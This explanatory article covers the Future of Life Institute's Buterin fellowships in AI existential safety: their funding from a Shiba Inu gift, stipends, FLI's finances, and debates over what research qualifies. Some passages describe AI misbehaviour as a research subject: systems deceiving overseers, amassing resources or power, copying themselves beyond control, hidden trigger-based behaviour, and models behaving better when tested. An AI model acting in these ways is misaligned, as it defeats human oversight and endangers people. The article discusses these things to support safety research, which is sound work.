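# The Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships in AI Existential Safety

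## What are the Buterin Fellowships?

The Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety are two awards for researchers who study how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and how to prevent it. One is for PhD students and the other is for postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary research posts after finishing a doctorate. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, launched both in September 2021 with money from a cryptocurrency gift by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain.

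### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. Volunteers ran it at first, coordinated by co-founder Victoria Krakovna. According to its *About us* page, FLI now has more than 20 full-time staff, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking. Its stated mission is to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks, and it focuses on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is its president.

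People outside AI research probably know the Future of Life Institute (FLI) best for its open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in the development of advanced AI and drew over 33,000 signatures, according to FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025). Such advocacy is a large part of FLI's work. FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024, and its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) puts $8.4 million of that under grantmaking and $5.3 million under policy work. Total spending rose to $46.2 million in 2025, according to FLI's audited *Financial Statements*. The fellowships are a small programme by head count, as FLI announced four new fellows in 2023 and four more in 2024.

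The fellowships use "existential" in a fairly strict sense. Georgiana Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, described existential risks as events that could cause human extinction or "permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential". Because the harm must be permanent, a pandemic that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe. It would probably be one if people permanently lost any say over their own future, even if everybody survived. The worry about AI is that very capable systems might pursue goals their makers never intended, and that people might then be unable to correct them or switch them off. FLI ties eligibility to this idea, so work on the safety of self-driving cars, for example, does not qualify by itself.

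### The usual ways to pay for a PhD or a postdoc

A PhD in computer science takes about five years in the United States, and students rarely pay for it themselves. Their tuition and a modest living stipend usually come from a grant held by their advisor, the professor who supervises them. A government agency or company awards the grant in return for certain research, and the advisor hires students to do it. A student who wants to work on something the grant doesn't cover has to persuade the advisor to stretch its terms, or do the work on the side.

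The other common way to fund a PhD is teaching. The department pays the student to run classes and mark exams, often for up to 20 hours a week. The student is free to choose a research subject but has less time to work on it.

In principle, an outside fellowship removes both constraints. It funds the student rather than a project, and the student costs the professor little or nothing. A professor with no grant for research on AI and extinction can then take on a student who wants to do it. But such fellowships are hard to win, and many end before the student finishes the degree. The best-known American one, the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, pays for three years.

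Postdocs depend even more on professors' grants, because a professor typically hires a postdoc to work on a particular funded project. A postdoc who already has a salary is much freer to choose what to study and where to work, provided a professor there agrees to host them.

The fellowship's effect must vary a lot from one fellow to the next. Many leading US departments promise several years of funding to every PhD student they admit. For a student with that promise and a sympathetic advisor, money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) mostly frees the advisor's grant for somebody else. If the advisor has no money for the subject, the research may not happen without the fellowship. FLI seems to have had students in the second situation in mind. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page opens the award to people who plan to do AI existential safety research in a PhD, and to existing students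 "who would not otherwise have funding" for it.

That last clause reflects an early change to the conditions. The *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), posted by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI on 23 September, described the PhD award as open to students starting in 2022 but not to those already enrolled. FLI revised its conditions within about two weeks.

### What each award pays

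The main terms have hardly moved since 2021.

| | PhD fellowship | Postdoctoral fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend (US, UK, Canada) | Up to $40,000 a year | $80,000 a year |
| Tuition and fees | Covered | Not applicable |
| Research fund | $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |
| Length | Five years, extension possible | Up to three years, with annual renewal |
| Help with applications | Fees for up to five PhD programmes, if FLI shortlists the applicant | None listed |
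| Events | Workshops and meetings with other researchers | Workshops and meetings with other researchers |

The research fund covers expenses such as travel and computing. The $10,000 appears to be annual. FLI's wording is a little unclear on this, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI described it as an annual sum for both awards, and the calls for applications list it as part of the annual funding. If so, a PhD fellow could receive up to $200,000 in stipends and $50,000 for research over five years, plus tuition. A postdoc would receive $240,000 over three years, plus up to $30,000 for research.

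The three years depend on annual renewal, which requires a satisfactory progress report, according to the call for the 2023 round posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user named mmfli. Postdocs also need a mentor, normally a professor at the host institution, who commits in writing to support them.

FLI's offer to reimburse application fees suits American PhD admissions, where many departments close applications in December and applicants often try several at once without knowing whether any will accept them. In its early rounds, FLI also invited shortlisted applicants to an information session about research groups suited to AI existential safety work. Few professors worked on the subject, so a promising student could easily have applied to the wrong places.

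The dollar figures apply only in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, but Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, called the fellowships a global programme with no geographic limits on applicants or host universities. Outside those three countries, FLI adjusted the amount "to match local conditions" but gave no formula. Some adjustment makes sense. One member of the first class went to ETH Zurich, and doctoral students in Switzerland are usually salaried employees in a country where $40,000 does not go far. In a cheaper country, the adjustment would presumably lower the amount. The amounts received by fellows outside the three countries are not public.

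### What $40,000 buys

FLI offered PhD students up to $40,000 a year in 2021. It offered the same amount in the round that closed in November 2025, according to Oregon State University's notice, *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*.

Prices went up in the meantime. The consumer price index for all urban consumers, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes, stood at 274.310 in September 2021 and at 324.800 in September 2025. Dividing the later figure by the earlier one gives 1.184, a rise of 18.4%. So the same stipend in September 2025 was worth

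$40,000 × 274.310 / 324.800 ≈ $33,800

in the money of September 2021, a loss of about 15.5%. To hold its value, the ceiling would have had to reach roughly $47,400. The postdoctoral stipend stayed at $80,000 and lost the same share. These are national averages, and a student's budget is mostly rent, so the loss in Berkeley or Boston could be larger or smaller.

The $40,000 ceiling affects fellows only if their programme's standard stipend is higher than that. In its calls for applications, FLI promises to cover the stipend of the student's own programme, up to the ceiling. The published terms do not specify whether the advisor, the department or FLI would pay any amount above it, or whether the student would have to go without.

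Graduate pay has risen at the University of California, Berkeley, which has hosted more of the PhD fellows than any other university. Under the agreement that ended a strike by graduate workers in 2022, the minimum for nine months of half-time teaching there rose to $36,500 from October 2024. That is about $4,060 a month, compared with $3,330 for a fellow at FLI's ceiling. A teaching assistant with no summer job would still earn slightly less over the year than the fellow, and would spend half the working week teaching. One with summer pay at the same rate would earn about $48,700. In 2025, the award therefore still freed up time, but it no longer looked generous as income.

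### The rounds from 2021 to 2026

In the first round, PhD applicants had only 36 days between the Center for Human-Compatible AI's notice and the deadline, and postdoctoral applicants had a week more. Starting with the second round, FLI moved the postdoctoral deadline to early January. Chen and Jin, two fellows from the first class, advertised the second round with the same funding amounts as the year before.

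| PhD deadline | Postdoctoral deadline | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | 5 November 2021 | 2022 |
| 15 November 2022 | 2 January 2023 | 2023 |
| 16 November 2023 | 2 January 2024 | 2024 |
| Late 2024, exact date unclear | Unclear | 2025 |
| 21 November 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 2026 |

FLI lists two PhD fellows in the class of 2025, so a PhD round must have taken place in 2024. FLI has a separate PhD fellowship in US-China AI governance, with the same pay, which closed on 20 November in 2024. The two PhD programmes shared a deadline in 2025, so they may have shared one in 2024 too. FLI took no applications in autumn 2026.

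### The Beneficial AI Foundation

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it runs both fellowships with the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF), but does not explain what BAIF does. FLI's PhD page and its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page have the same single sentence about BAIF.

According to Grantable's *Beneficial Ai Foundation*, a profile that draws on US tax filings, BAIF is a small foundation in Wilmington, Delaware, and Tegmark, FLI's president, is also its president and treasurer. FLI's auditors treat BAIF and FLI as related organisations. At the end of 2025, BAIF owed FLI $163,034 for payroll and other costs that FLI had paid on its behalf under a cost-sharing agreement. That sum could include staff time on the fellowships, but the accounts do not break it down.

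BAIF probably didn't matter much at the beginning. Its tax data start in 2022, when its expenses were $821, too little to fund a fellow. In 2024 it made two grants worth about $360,000 together. Impala, another database of funders, lists the University of California at Berkeley as one recipient, with $440,300 in total.

That could well be fellowship money. Funders often pay a fellow's university, which passes on the stipend, and Berkeley has hosted six of the PhD fellows and one of the postdocs. But Berkeley also has several AI safety research groups that BAIF might fund, and neither database gives a purpose for the payments. It is reasonable to guess that BAIF has paid for some of the fellows at Berkeley, though the tax data are also compatible with it having paid for none.

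## Where did the money come from, and how much went to fellows?

The money for the fellowships came from Shiba Inu (SHIB), a meme coin. Meme coins are cryptocurrencies that start as jokes and have little use beyond speculation. SHIB's creators sent Buterin half of the coin's supply to help promote it, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. They did not need his permission, because anyone can send tokens to a public Ethereum address. When SHIB's price shot up in spring 2021, Buterin's holding was worth billions of dollars on paper. He gave part of it to FLI and part to Covid relief in India, and destroyed most of the rest.

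Buterin, who has since criticised FLI's political strategy, expected FLI to get only $10–25 million for its share. FLI got about $500 million.

His guess was plausible because a large holding of tokens can sell for much less than its paper value. Paper value is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, which may come from quite small trades. Somebody who sells trillions of tokens soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept lower and lower offers, and news of the sale can scare off other buyers. FLI valued the non-cash gifts it received in 2021 at $665.9 million, according to Intellispect, a database that reproduces charities' tax returns, so Buterin expected FLI to get between 1.5% and 3.8% of the paper value. Demand for SHIB in 2021 turned out to be far greater than he expected.

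### The gap between the gift's value and the cash

ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page of figures from the charity's annual Form 990 tax returns, shows that FLI's contributions rose from $0.5 million in 2020 to $670.5 million in 2021. All but $4.6 million of the 2021 total was non-cash. The public version of the form omits donors' names, but FLI's *Finances* page calls Buterin "our largest donor by far", so it seems safe to assume that nearly all of the non-cash total was his SHIB.

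A charity that receives tokens records them at their market value on the day they arrive. If it then sells them for less, it reports the difference separately, as a loss. FLI reported a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, nearly 19% of the value of the non-cash gifts. The $670.5 million was therefore never money in the bank. A rough figure for the cash is

$665.9 million − $123.6 million = $542.3 million

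This would be right if FLI sold every token in 2021 and lost money on nothing else. But Intellispect also shows $123.9 million of "other assets" at year's end, some or all of which could have been unsold cryptocurrency. If all of it was, FLI had raised only about $418 million by then. Buterin's $500 million falls between the two figures, and the tax data don't allow a more exact one.

### Where the money went in 2022

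FLI's net assets fell from $537.1 million at the start of 2022 to $11.6 million at the end of the year. In the table below, the 2021 figures come from the tax return, and the later ones come from FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* and *Audited Financial Statements*.

| Year | Contributions | Gain or loss on assets | Grants to charities | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5m | −$123.6m | $13.4m | $537.1m |
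| 2022 | $0.02m | −$150.8m | $372.7m | $11.6m |
| 2023 | $4.9m | +$0.9m | $9.2m | $1.2m |
| 2024 | $21.1m | +$0.01m | $7.3m | $5.1m |

FLI's investment losses of $150.8 million equaled 28% of what it had at the start of 2022. This figure includes losses on assets FLI still held as well as those it sold. The accounts give one figure for all investments, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from cryptocurrency.

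FLI granted most of the rest to other charities, and the largest identifiable grants went to two organisations that FLI was setting up. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a funder profile that copies the grant schedules in FLI's tax returns, includes five grants from 2022.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162,587,667 | To establish the foundation |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25,025,000 | To establish and fund the foundation |
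| Improve the News Foundation | $2,950,000 | To improve the "informational ecosystem" |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | $1,113,685 | To launch Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity project |
| Good Ventures Foundation | $161,865 | To support a fellowship for machine-learning researchers |

Kindora wrongly dates all five grants to 2025. Lightcone's return for 2022, which Siviq reproduces, has the same $162,587,667, and Cause IQ shows that the Future of Life Foundation received its $25,025,000 in 2022. The Wise Ancestors grant appears in Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023). The evidence for the other two, the Improve the News and Good Ventures grants, is less direct. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* counts five grants in 2022, and these two are the only others left on Kindora's list once it is matched to Grantable's figures for 2023 and 2024.

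These five grants total $191.8 million. That leaves $180.9 million, nearly half of the $372.7 million, without a named recipient. FLI's annual report mentions four more grants from 2022, to the University of Southern California, the Foresight Institute, Cambridge and Berkeley, but they total only $2.6 million. Some of the rest may have gone abroad, since charities report foreign grants on a separate schedule that doesn't require them to make recipients' names public. This is a guess, and a full list of grants from FLI would show whether it is right.

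The same annual report gives FLI's total expenditure in 2022 as $4.4 million. The underlying table covers salaries, outreach and other running costs, but not grants. The report does not show that hundreds of millions of dollars left FLI's accounts that year.

### How FLI is funded now

Much of FLI's current income comes from the Lightcone Foundation, one of the two organisations FLI set up in 2022. Lightcone's four directors that year, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, were also on FLI's board. It had no employees. According to Siviq, Lightcone received $112.6 million in publicly traded securities and ended its first year with $147.7 million. By then it had made one grant, of $10 million, to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, which makes grants from it on the donor's advice.

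FLI itself had only $1.2 million left at the end of 2023. In 2024 it received $21.1 million in contributions, all but about $87,000 of it as investments from a source not named in the accounts. According to FLI's finances page, individual and new donors gave $85,000 in 2024, and the endowment covered the difference between income and spending. But FLI spent $17.4 million that year, far more than it had at the start, so the endowment must have been held by another organisation, most likely Lightcone.

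The Future of Life Institute's 2025 accounts show $45.2 million in grants from Lightcone, out of total revenue of $45.4 million. The auditors noted that one donor supplied 99% of revenue, and given those amounts, that donor must have been Lightcone.

No document traces the 2025 money back to SHIB, but strong circumstantial evidence makes the link probable. FLI had $2.4 million before Buterin's 2021 gift and raised about $22,000 in donations in 2022, so practically everything it gave Lightcone in 2022 must have come from that gift. Lightcone also had enough money to fund the 2025 grants. Even if it was the source of all the investments that FLI received in 2023 and 2024, those investments and the 2025 grants total $70.5 million, less than half of what Lightcone held at the end of 2022. But Lightcone may have received money from other donors since then, and the 2025 accounts do not mention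 Buterin.

FLI describes the gift as "unconditional". FLI could spend the money on advocacy, research or anything else within its charitable purposes, and did not have to spend a particular share on fellows.

### The $25 million programme

FLI set aside $25 million, about 5% of what it raised, for the multi-year grants programme that included the fellowships. Gilgallon announced the programme, which aimed to reduce existential risk, in July 2021 and credited both Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community". The amount matches the top of the range that Buterin had expected FLI to raise, though this may be a coincidence.

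The programme would fund projects, particularly research, through Shiba Inu Grants. It would also fund people through Buterin Fellowships, to bring more talent into the field. Gilgallon did not say how FLI would divide the $25 million between the two.

The original plan covered more than AI. Its aims included improving international cooperation and preventing political crises that would damage it. The fellowship part could have included summer programmes for high school students and internships for undergraduates, as well as support for graduate students and postdocs. By September 2021 FLI had narrowed this to PhD and postdoctoral fellowships in AI existential safety.

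### What the fellowships probably cost

FLI has not published a total for the fellowships, and its tax returns do not include one. Kindora's list shows no direct grants to the fellows' universities, possibly because the payments went through a donor-advised fund. FLI gave the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $10 million in 2021 for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission", and any grants from that money would appear in the community foundation's accounts rather than FLI's.

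Only one grant in the list clearly concerns fellowships, the $161,865 to Good Ventures, which funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy ran its own fellowship for machine-learning students and split the cost of some fellows with FLI. The grant looks like all or part of FLI's share.

The total therefore has to be an estimate. It rests on the following assumptions:

- There are 19 fellows: nine in the class of 2022, four each in 2023 and 2024, and two PhD fellows in 2025. All four in the class of 2024 count as PhD fellows, who cost more, so the total is too high if any of them was a postdoc.
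- Every PhD fellow stays for five years and every postdoc for three. They all receive the full US stipend and a research fund of $10,000 a year.
- Tuition and fees cost between $10,000 and $60,000 a year. This range is a guess and does not come from FLI. The low end allows for cheap public universities, and the high end for private American ones that charge the full price.
- Open Philanthropy paid half the cost of at most eight fellows, the whole first PhD class. Its own fellowship ended with the class of 2022, so later Buterin fellows probably had no such arrangement.
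- Staff time, workshops, application fees and extensions are left out.

On these assumptions, a PhD fellow costs $250,000 in stipend and research money, plus $50,000 to $300,000 in tuition. A postdoc costs $270,000. The sums below cover 17 PhD fellows and two postdocs.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| PhD stipends and research funds | $4.25m | $4.25m |
| PhD tuition and fees | $0.85m | $5.10m |
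| Postdocs | $0.54m | $0.54m |
| Open Philanthropy's halves | −$1.20m | $0 |
| **Total** | **$4.4m** | **$9.9m** |

The low estimate assumes that Open Philanthropy shared the cost of all eight PhD fellows in the first class. The high estimate subtracts nothing for joint funding, so it must be too high, since some fellows were jointly funded, but it gives a ceiling. The actual figure is probably in between, because at these rates the $161,865 Good Ventures grant would pay half the cost of three to five PhD fellows for one year, though it could also have covered fewer fellows for longer.

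So the fellowships would take up 18% to 40% of the $25 million programme, and 0.9% to 2% of the $500 million that FLI raised from the gift. These figures cover the fellows' full terms, so FLI will not have paid the whole amount yet. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, because some fellows were already partway through their degrees when their funding started and need fewer than five years of it, and others may leave early for a job. FLI's partner, BAIF, may also have paid for some of the fellows at Berkeley.

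Tuition is by far the biggest uncertainty in the total, and a mistake in the number of fellows would matter less. Each extra PhD fellow would add $300,000 to $550,000 and each extra postdoc up to $270,000, so a class of 2026 as large as the earlier ones would add a few million dollars at most. Even with 27 more PhD fellows at $550,000 each, the total would stay below $25 million.

The fellowships are also small compared with FLI's other spending on AI safety. In 2023, with two classes in place, they would have cost between $0.8 million and $1.4 million for a full year, before subtracting Open Philanthropy's share. That year, FLI listed a grant of $1,858,000 to FAR AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, and another of $1,401,000 to the Alignment Research Center, for a team that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. FLI also lost $150.8 million on investments in 2022, enough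 to fund all 19 fellows at least fifteen times.

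## What counts as AI existential safety research?

Applicants must propose what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls AI existential safety research. FLI's definition, which is the same for both fellowships, covers two kinds of work. One is analysis of how AI would be most likely to cause an existential catastrophe and which research could reduce that risk. The other is technical research that could, if it succeeds, help people reduce the risk to "extremely low levels".

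The Center for Human-Compatible AI summarized AI existential safety research in its launch notice as "things that are aimed at reducing existential risk from AI". FLI's full definition also requires a plausible way for the work's results to reduce that risk.

### Analysing the risk

FLI gives two examples of analysis. A researcher could list technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce the risk, or argue that somebody else's list is misguided. A researcher could also identify properties that make an AI system much more or less likely to cause a catastrophe, and work out how to measure them.

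Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, did much of this before the fellowships existed. They explained how each of 29 areas of AI research might help humanity survive and how it might backfire.

Critch and Krueger also defined a property they called prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change. A system could be prepotent without being smarter than people at everything. It might copy itself and use up resources too fast for anybody to intervene, much as a virus can kill an animal without outwitting it. Critch and Krueger think the result would probably be fatal to humanity unless people had worked hard to make the system safe. Humans, unlike machines, need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable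 air, clean water and complicated food.

They then sorted the ways this could happen by what the developers did and knew. The system might emerge from the work of several teams, or a single team might build it. A single team might not realise that nobody could stop the system, or that people could not survive it. If the team knew both, it might still release the system on purpose, or somebody might steal it or let it out by accident. These distinctions matter for prevention because better testing would help a team that had misjudged its own system but would do little to prevent theft.

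A student could, for example, try to estimate which of these routes is most likely, since FLI's definition refers to the "most probable" ones and Critch and Krueger did not make that estimate. Critch and Krueger also gave no test for prepotence, so a student could try to measure one ingredient of it, such as how well a system can copy itself onto new computers.

### Technical work

FLI lists five kinds of technical research:

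- Interpretability and verification. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to explain its behaviour, and verification means proving that a system meets a specification.
- Work on giving AI systems objectives that do not encourage them to deceive their overseers, amass resources or do other existentially risky things.
- Formalisms, or mathematical frameworks, for analysing advanced AI.
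- Protection of advanced AI against cybersecurity threats to its integrity, for example somebody secretly altering a model.
- Solutions to the problems that analysts have identified as important, or benchmarks that make it easier for other researchers to work on them.

Interpretability is a huge field, and most of it has no obvious link to extinction, so FLI counts it only "to the extent that" it helps people judge whether a system could cause a catastrophe in circumstances that may differ from those they have observed. A system might behave well through months of testing and then badly once it controls something important. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, but examining its internal workings might. FLI also requires formalisms to be relevant to predicting and preventing catastrophes, but it sets no such condition for cybersecurity.

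The phrase makes relevance a matter of degree, and FLI does not set a minimum. The rest of the wording is fairly broad. The research only has to help "if successful", so a long shot can qualify, and it only has to "assist humanity", so a project doesn't have to solve the whole problem.

Policy research fits the definition less easily. A thesis on AI treaties is not technical work, so it would have to qualify as analysis of the risk, but FLI's examples of analysis mostly concern technical problems and the properties of AI systems. FLI probably intended this, since it had a separate PhD fellowship for US-China AI governance.

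### The two exclusions

FLI calls work to prevent harms that are not existential valuable but "simply outside the scope of this fellowship". Its examples are keeping autonomous vehicles from colliding and keeping systems that predict reoffending from discriminating by race.

FLI also excludes work that makes AI more competent in general, such as improving generative models or building agents that can pursue goals with incomplete information about their surroundings. It does not explain why, but two obvious reasons are that companies already spend heavily on making AI more capable and that more capable systems could increase the danger.

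Either kind of work can still qualify as part of a "coherent plan" for generalising it and applying it to minimise existential risk. The applicant has to argue that the result would carry over to other systems, including much more capable ones, and somebody then has to use it in a way that makes a catastrophe less likely. FLI does not specify how detailed or convincing the plan must be, which leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgement.

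### Four hypothetical proposals

Suppose a student wants to build an interpretability tool that shows a bank which facts led a model to reject a loan. The tool could be very useful, but it would not meet FLI's condition, because it explains decisions the model has already made. The student would have a better case with a tool for finding hidden behaviour. The student could test it by training a model to behave badly only after a rare trigger, then checking whether the tool can find the problem without the trigger. The student would also have to argue that the tool could work on larger models, and that the hidden behaviour resembles something dangerous, such as deceiving the people in charge.

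A fairness audit is harder to defend, because checking whether a crime-prediction model wrongly labels Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones is almost exactly FLI's example of work outside the scope. The student could argue that the same method would expose other things that an advanced system conceals. Critch (2020) makes a more ambitious argument in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He thinks governments find it easier to make demands of AI companies once researchers have shown that the demands are technically feasible. On this view, fairness research helps to establish that society can regulate AI at all, which could matter a great deal when the demand is to avoid extinction. Critch gave the field 6 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, though he called his scores entirely subjective. But this argument supports fairness research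 as a whole, and the student would still have to explain what this particular audit adds.

Suppose a student wants self-driving cars to crash less often in the rain. Collecting more data on wet roads would not qualify, but a method that lets a car trained in dry weather recognise that conditions have changed, and pull over, might qualify. The student would need to show that the method also works for, say, an AI agent managing a computer network, which has no obvious equivalent of pulling over. It would also be important to find out where the method fails. Critch and Krueger warn that a technique that works on today's systems but not on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security.

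Even then, reviewers could disagree about whether the work would help. Critch gave this kind of research, on robustness to unfamiliar conditions, only 1 out of 10. He expects companies to release products once they are reliable enough, so better methods would mostly lead to earlier releases. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who shares Critch's goal of preventing extinction, disputed this in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that if companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, better methods should also make the released products more reliable.

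A benchmark for power-seeking, meaning an AI system's gathering of money, access or influence beyond what its task requires, would be the easiest of the four to defend. FLI's examples include both benchmarks and systems that amass resources, so the applicant could spend most of the proposal on whether the benchmark measures power-seeking well. A capable agent might acquire more resources because it is better at its job, so the benchmark would need tasks where the necessary resources are known and any excess can be identified. The student would also have to consider whether a model could recognise the test and behave better than usual, and whether the score predicts its behaviour elsewhere, since a low score in a toy game would be weak evidence about an agent with a real bank account.

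### Where the term came from

FLI probably took the term "AI existential safety" from Critch and Krueger's report of June 2020. They deliberately distinguished existential safety from AI safety in general, though they may not have been the first to use the term.

Critch made the case for a separate term in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a podcast episode from a year before the fellowships began. Around 2015 and 2016, AI safety became a respectable subject, and people who worried about extinction started to use the phrase as a euphemism. As a result, Critch had often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars was "not really AI safety", which makes little sense if the words are taken literally. A separate term would let both groups say what they mean.

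The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not credit Critch and Krueger in its definition, so the evidence for a link is circumstantial. But FLI published the interview, it uses self-driving cars to make the same distinction, and Krueger is on FLI's public list of researchers in the field, the *AI Existential Safety Community*.

FLI did not adopt Critch and Krueger's scope, however. They limited their report to human extinction, leaving out futures in which people survive but civilisation stagnates for good or goes irreparably wrong, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts as existential risks. Their main reason was that people can argue endlessly about which futures are bad enough to count, but can agree relatively easily on what extinction is and that it should not happen. Critch added in the podcast that computer scientists have little patience for vague concepts.

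FLI's definition also includes permanent losses that people survive, as did its July 2021 grants announcement. FLI therefore seems to have combined Critch and Krueger's term with Bostrom's scope. A project on how AI could keep a dictatorship in power forever would fit FLI's definition but not Critch and Krueger's. Critch moved closer to Bostrom in a November 2020 post, which extended the term to risks as morally serious as extinction.

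FLI's technical examples are mostly about the behaviour and objectives of individual AI systems, but Critch thinks a catastrophe is more likely to come from many systems interacting, even if each one does what its owner wants. He compares this to pollution, which nobody wants but many people cause because each polluter gets the benefit while everyone shares the harm. FLI's wording allows for research on this, but its examples don't indicate that it is a major concern.

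### The case for an explicit definition

A funder with a narrow aim has good reason to define it explicitly. In the podcast, Critch pointed to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Somebody who found the idea of existential risk ridiculous could read it without difficulty, since it discusses problems such as robots that knock over vases. This helped it reach a wide audience, but it also means that an applicant could work on "AI safety" for five years without thinking about extinction. An explicit definition lets reviewers ask how a project on such problems would help reduce existential risk.

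The Future of Life Institute also argued in 2021 that the greatest risks receive remarkably little funding given their importance. If so, a fund that supported all useful AI research would spread its money over many subjects that other funders already cover.

Motive matters more for a fellowship than for an ordinary project grant, because PhD students often change projects and FLI cannot know in year one what a fellow will be doing in year four. A fellow who cares about existential risk will probably choose the next project with that in mind. FLI's definition applies to the research, not the applicant's beliefs, so it is only an indirect test of motive. An applicant who has thought about the problem for years should find it easier to write a coherent plan, but a clever applicant could learn the vocabulary in a few weeks.

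### Does it reward people for stating the right beliefs?

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this kind of framing leads to gatekeeping. They want "AI safety" to cover all work that aims to reduce harm from AI. They point out that most safety experiments use existing systems, so linking the results to future catastrophes requires the extra premise that the lessons will carry over. Two papers could report similar experiments and differ only in whether the researchers state that premise. Researchers who state it will tend to be those who already believe in catastrophic risk, and a funder who looks for it will favour them even if their experiments are no better.

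Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. FLI would therefore not satisfy them by replying that it uses a different name for its subject and leaves "AI safety" to others. They want funders to be open to research that does not mention catastrophic or existential risk.

A better reply is that the premise is itself a scientific question. Critch and Krueger regard the question of which safety methods will generalise as an important source of research problems. An applicant who has a way to test whether a method will generalise offers more than a statement of belief. FLI is also choosing people for several years of future work, so it has more reason to care about their plans than a journal does when judging a finished paper.

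This seems right, but it does not remove the unfairness. A student in a group that often discusses existential risk will know how to write the argument, while an equally good student elsewhere may not. FLI could reduce the problem by helping promising applicants develop the connection, though this would take staff time.

### Does it turn away useful work?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that ordinary and catastrophic harms often have the same causes. Language models can produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text in their training data. If AI helps somebody permanently end democracy, the methods may be larger versions of the misinformation that social scientists already study. A funder that ignores ordinary harms could miss ideas that would help with catastrophic ones.

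Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, provide some evidence that much safety research does not need existential framing. They searched two academic databases in November 2023, added papers by following citations, and narrowed about 2,800 results to 383. These covered eight types of risk, and the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that existential framing excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons.

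Their review shows that a large field exists, but it is less useful for judging FLI's definition. "Robust" was one of their search terms, which may partly explain why they found so many papers on noisy data. They also left out most research that had not been peer-reviewed, including posts on the online forums where people often discuss existential risk. They did not estimate how much any of the 383 papers would reduce the chance of extinction, which is what FLI wants to know.

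FLI's "coherent plan" clause partly answers this objection, since it allows work on ordinary harms with a credible link to existential ones. The fellowship still excludes work whose link nobody can see yet, and useful ideas sometimes come from unexpected places. FLI accepts that loss in exchange for focus, a tradeoff that is easier to defend for one small fellowship than for a government agency that funds most of a field.

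The deeper disagreement is about priorities. Catastrophic risks might get less attention under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's approach. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on these risks should compete on its merits, and that funders will still choose it if it prevents the most harm. They suspect that it does not. Someone who thinks AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone will expect this research to win nearly every time. On that view, FLI's definition saves reviewers some effort but rarely changes which work gets funded.

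### Does it depend on contested forecasts?

Experts disagree widely about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that if advocates tie safety to existential risk, people who reject forecasts of catastrophe will also resist safety measures.

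But FLI does not require applicants to accept any particular probability of catastrophe. Critch and Krueger likewise explicitly declined to argue that one was likely. Critch said in the podcast that he wanted to reach readers who put the risk at 30%, at 1% or far lower, as long as they were willing to think about it. There may be many such people. In Field's survey of 111 people, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though the sample is small and "catastrophic" is broader than "existential". Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

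Applicants still have to guess what future AI systems will be like to claim that a method will work on them, and reviewers have to decide whether the guess is reasonable. Insights into the transformer, the design behind today's language models, might not apply to whatever replaces it. A reviewer who expects a new design soon would mark down a proposal to study transformers that another reviewer would fund.

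The effect on public debate is harder to assess. Critch and Krueger themselves warned that too many false alarms could lead people to stop listening, and that the subject could become as politically divisive as climate change. A fellowship for a few researchers a year probably adds little to these risks compared with FLI's public campaigns, which reach far more people.

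## How were fellows chosen, and what community did they join?

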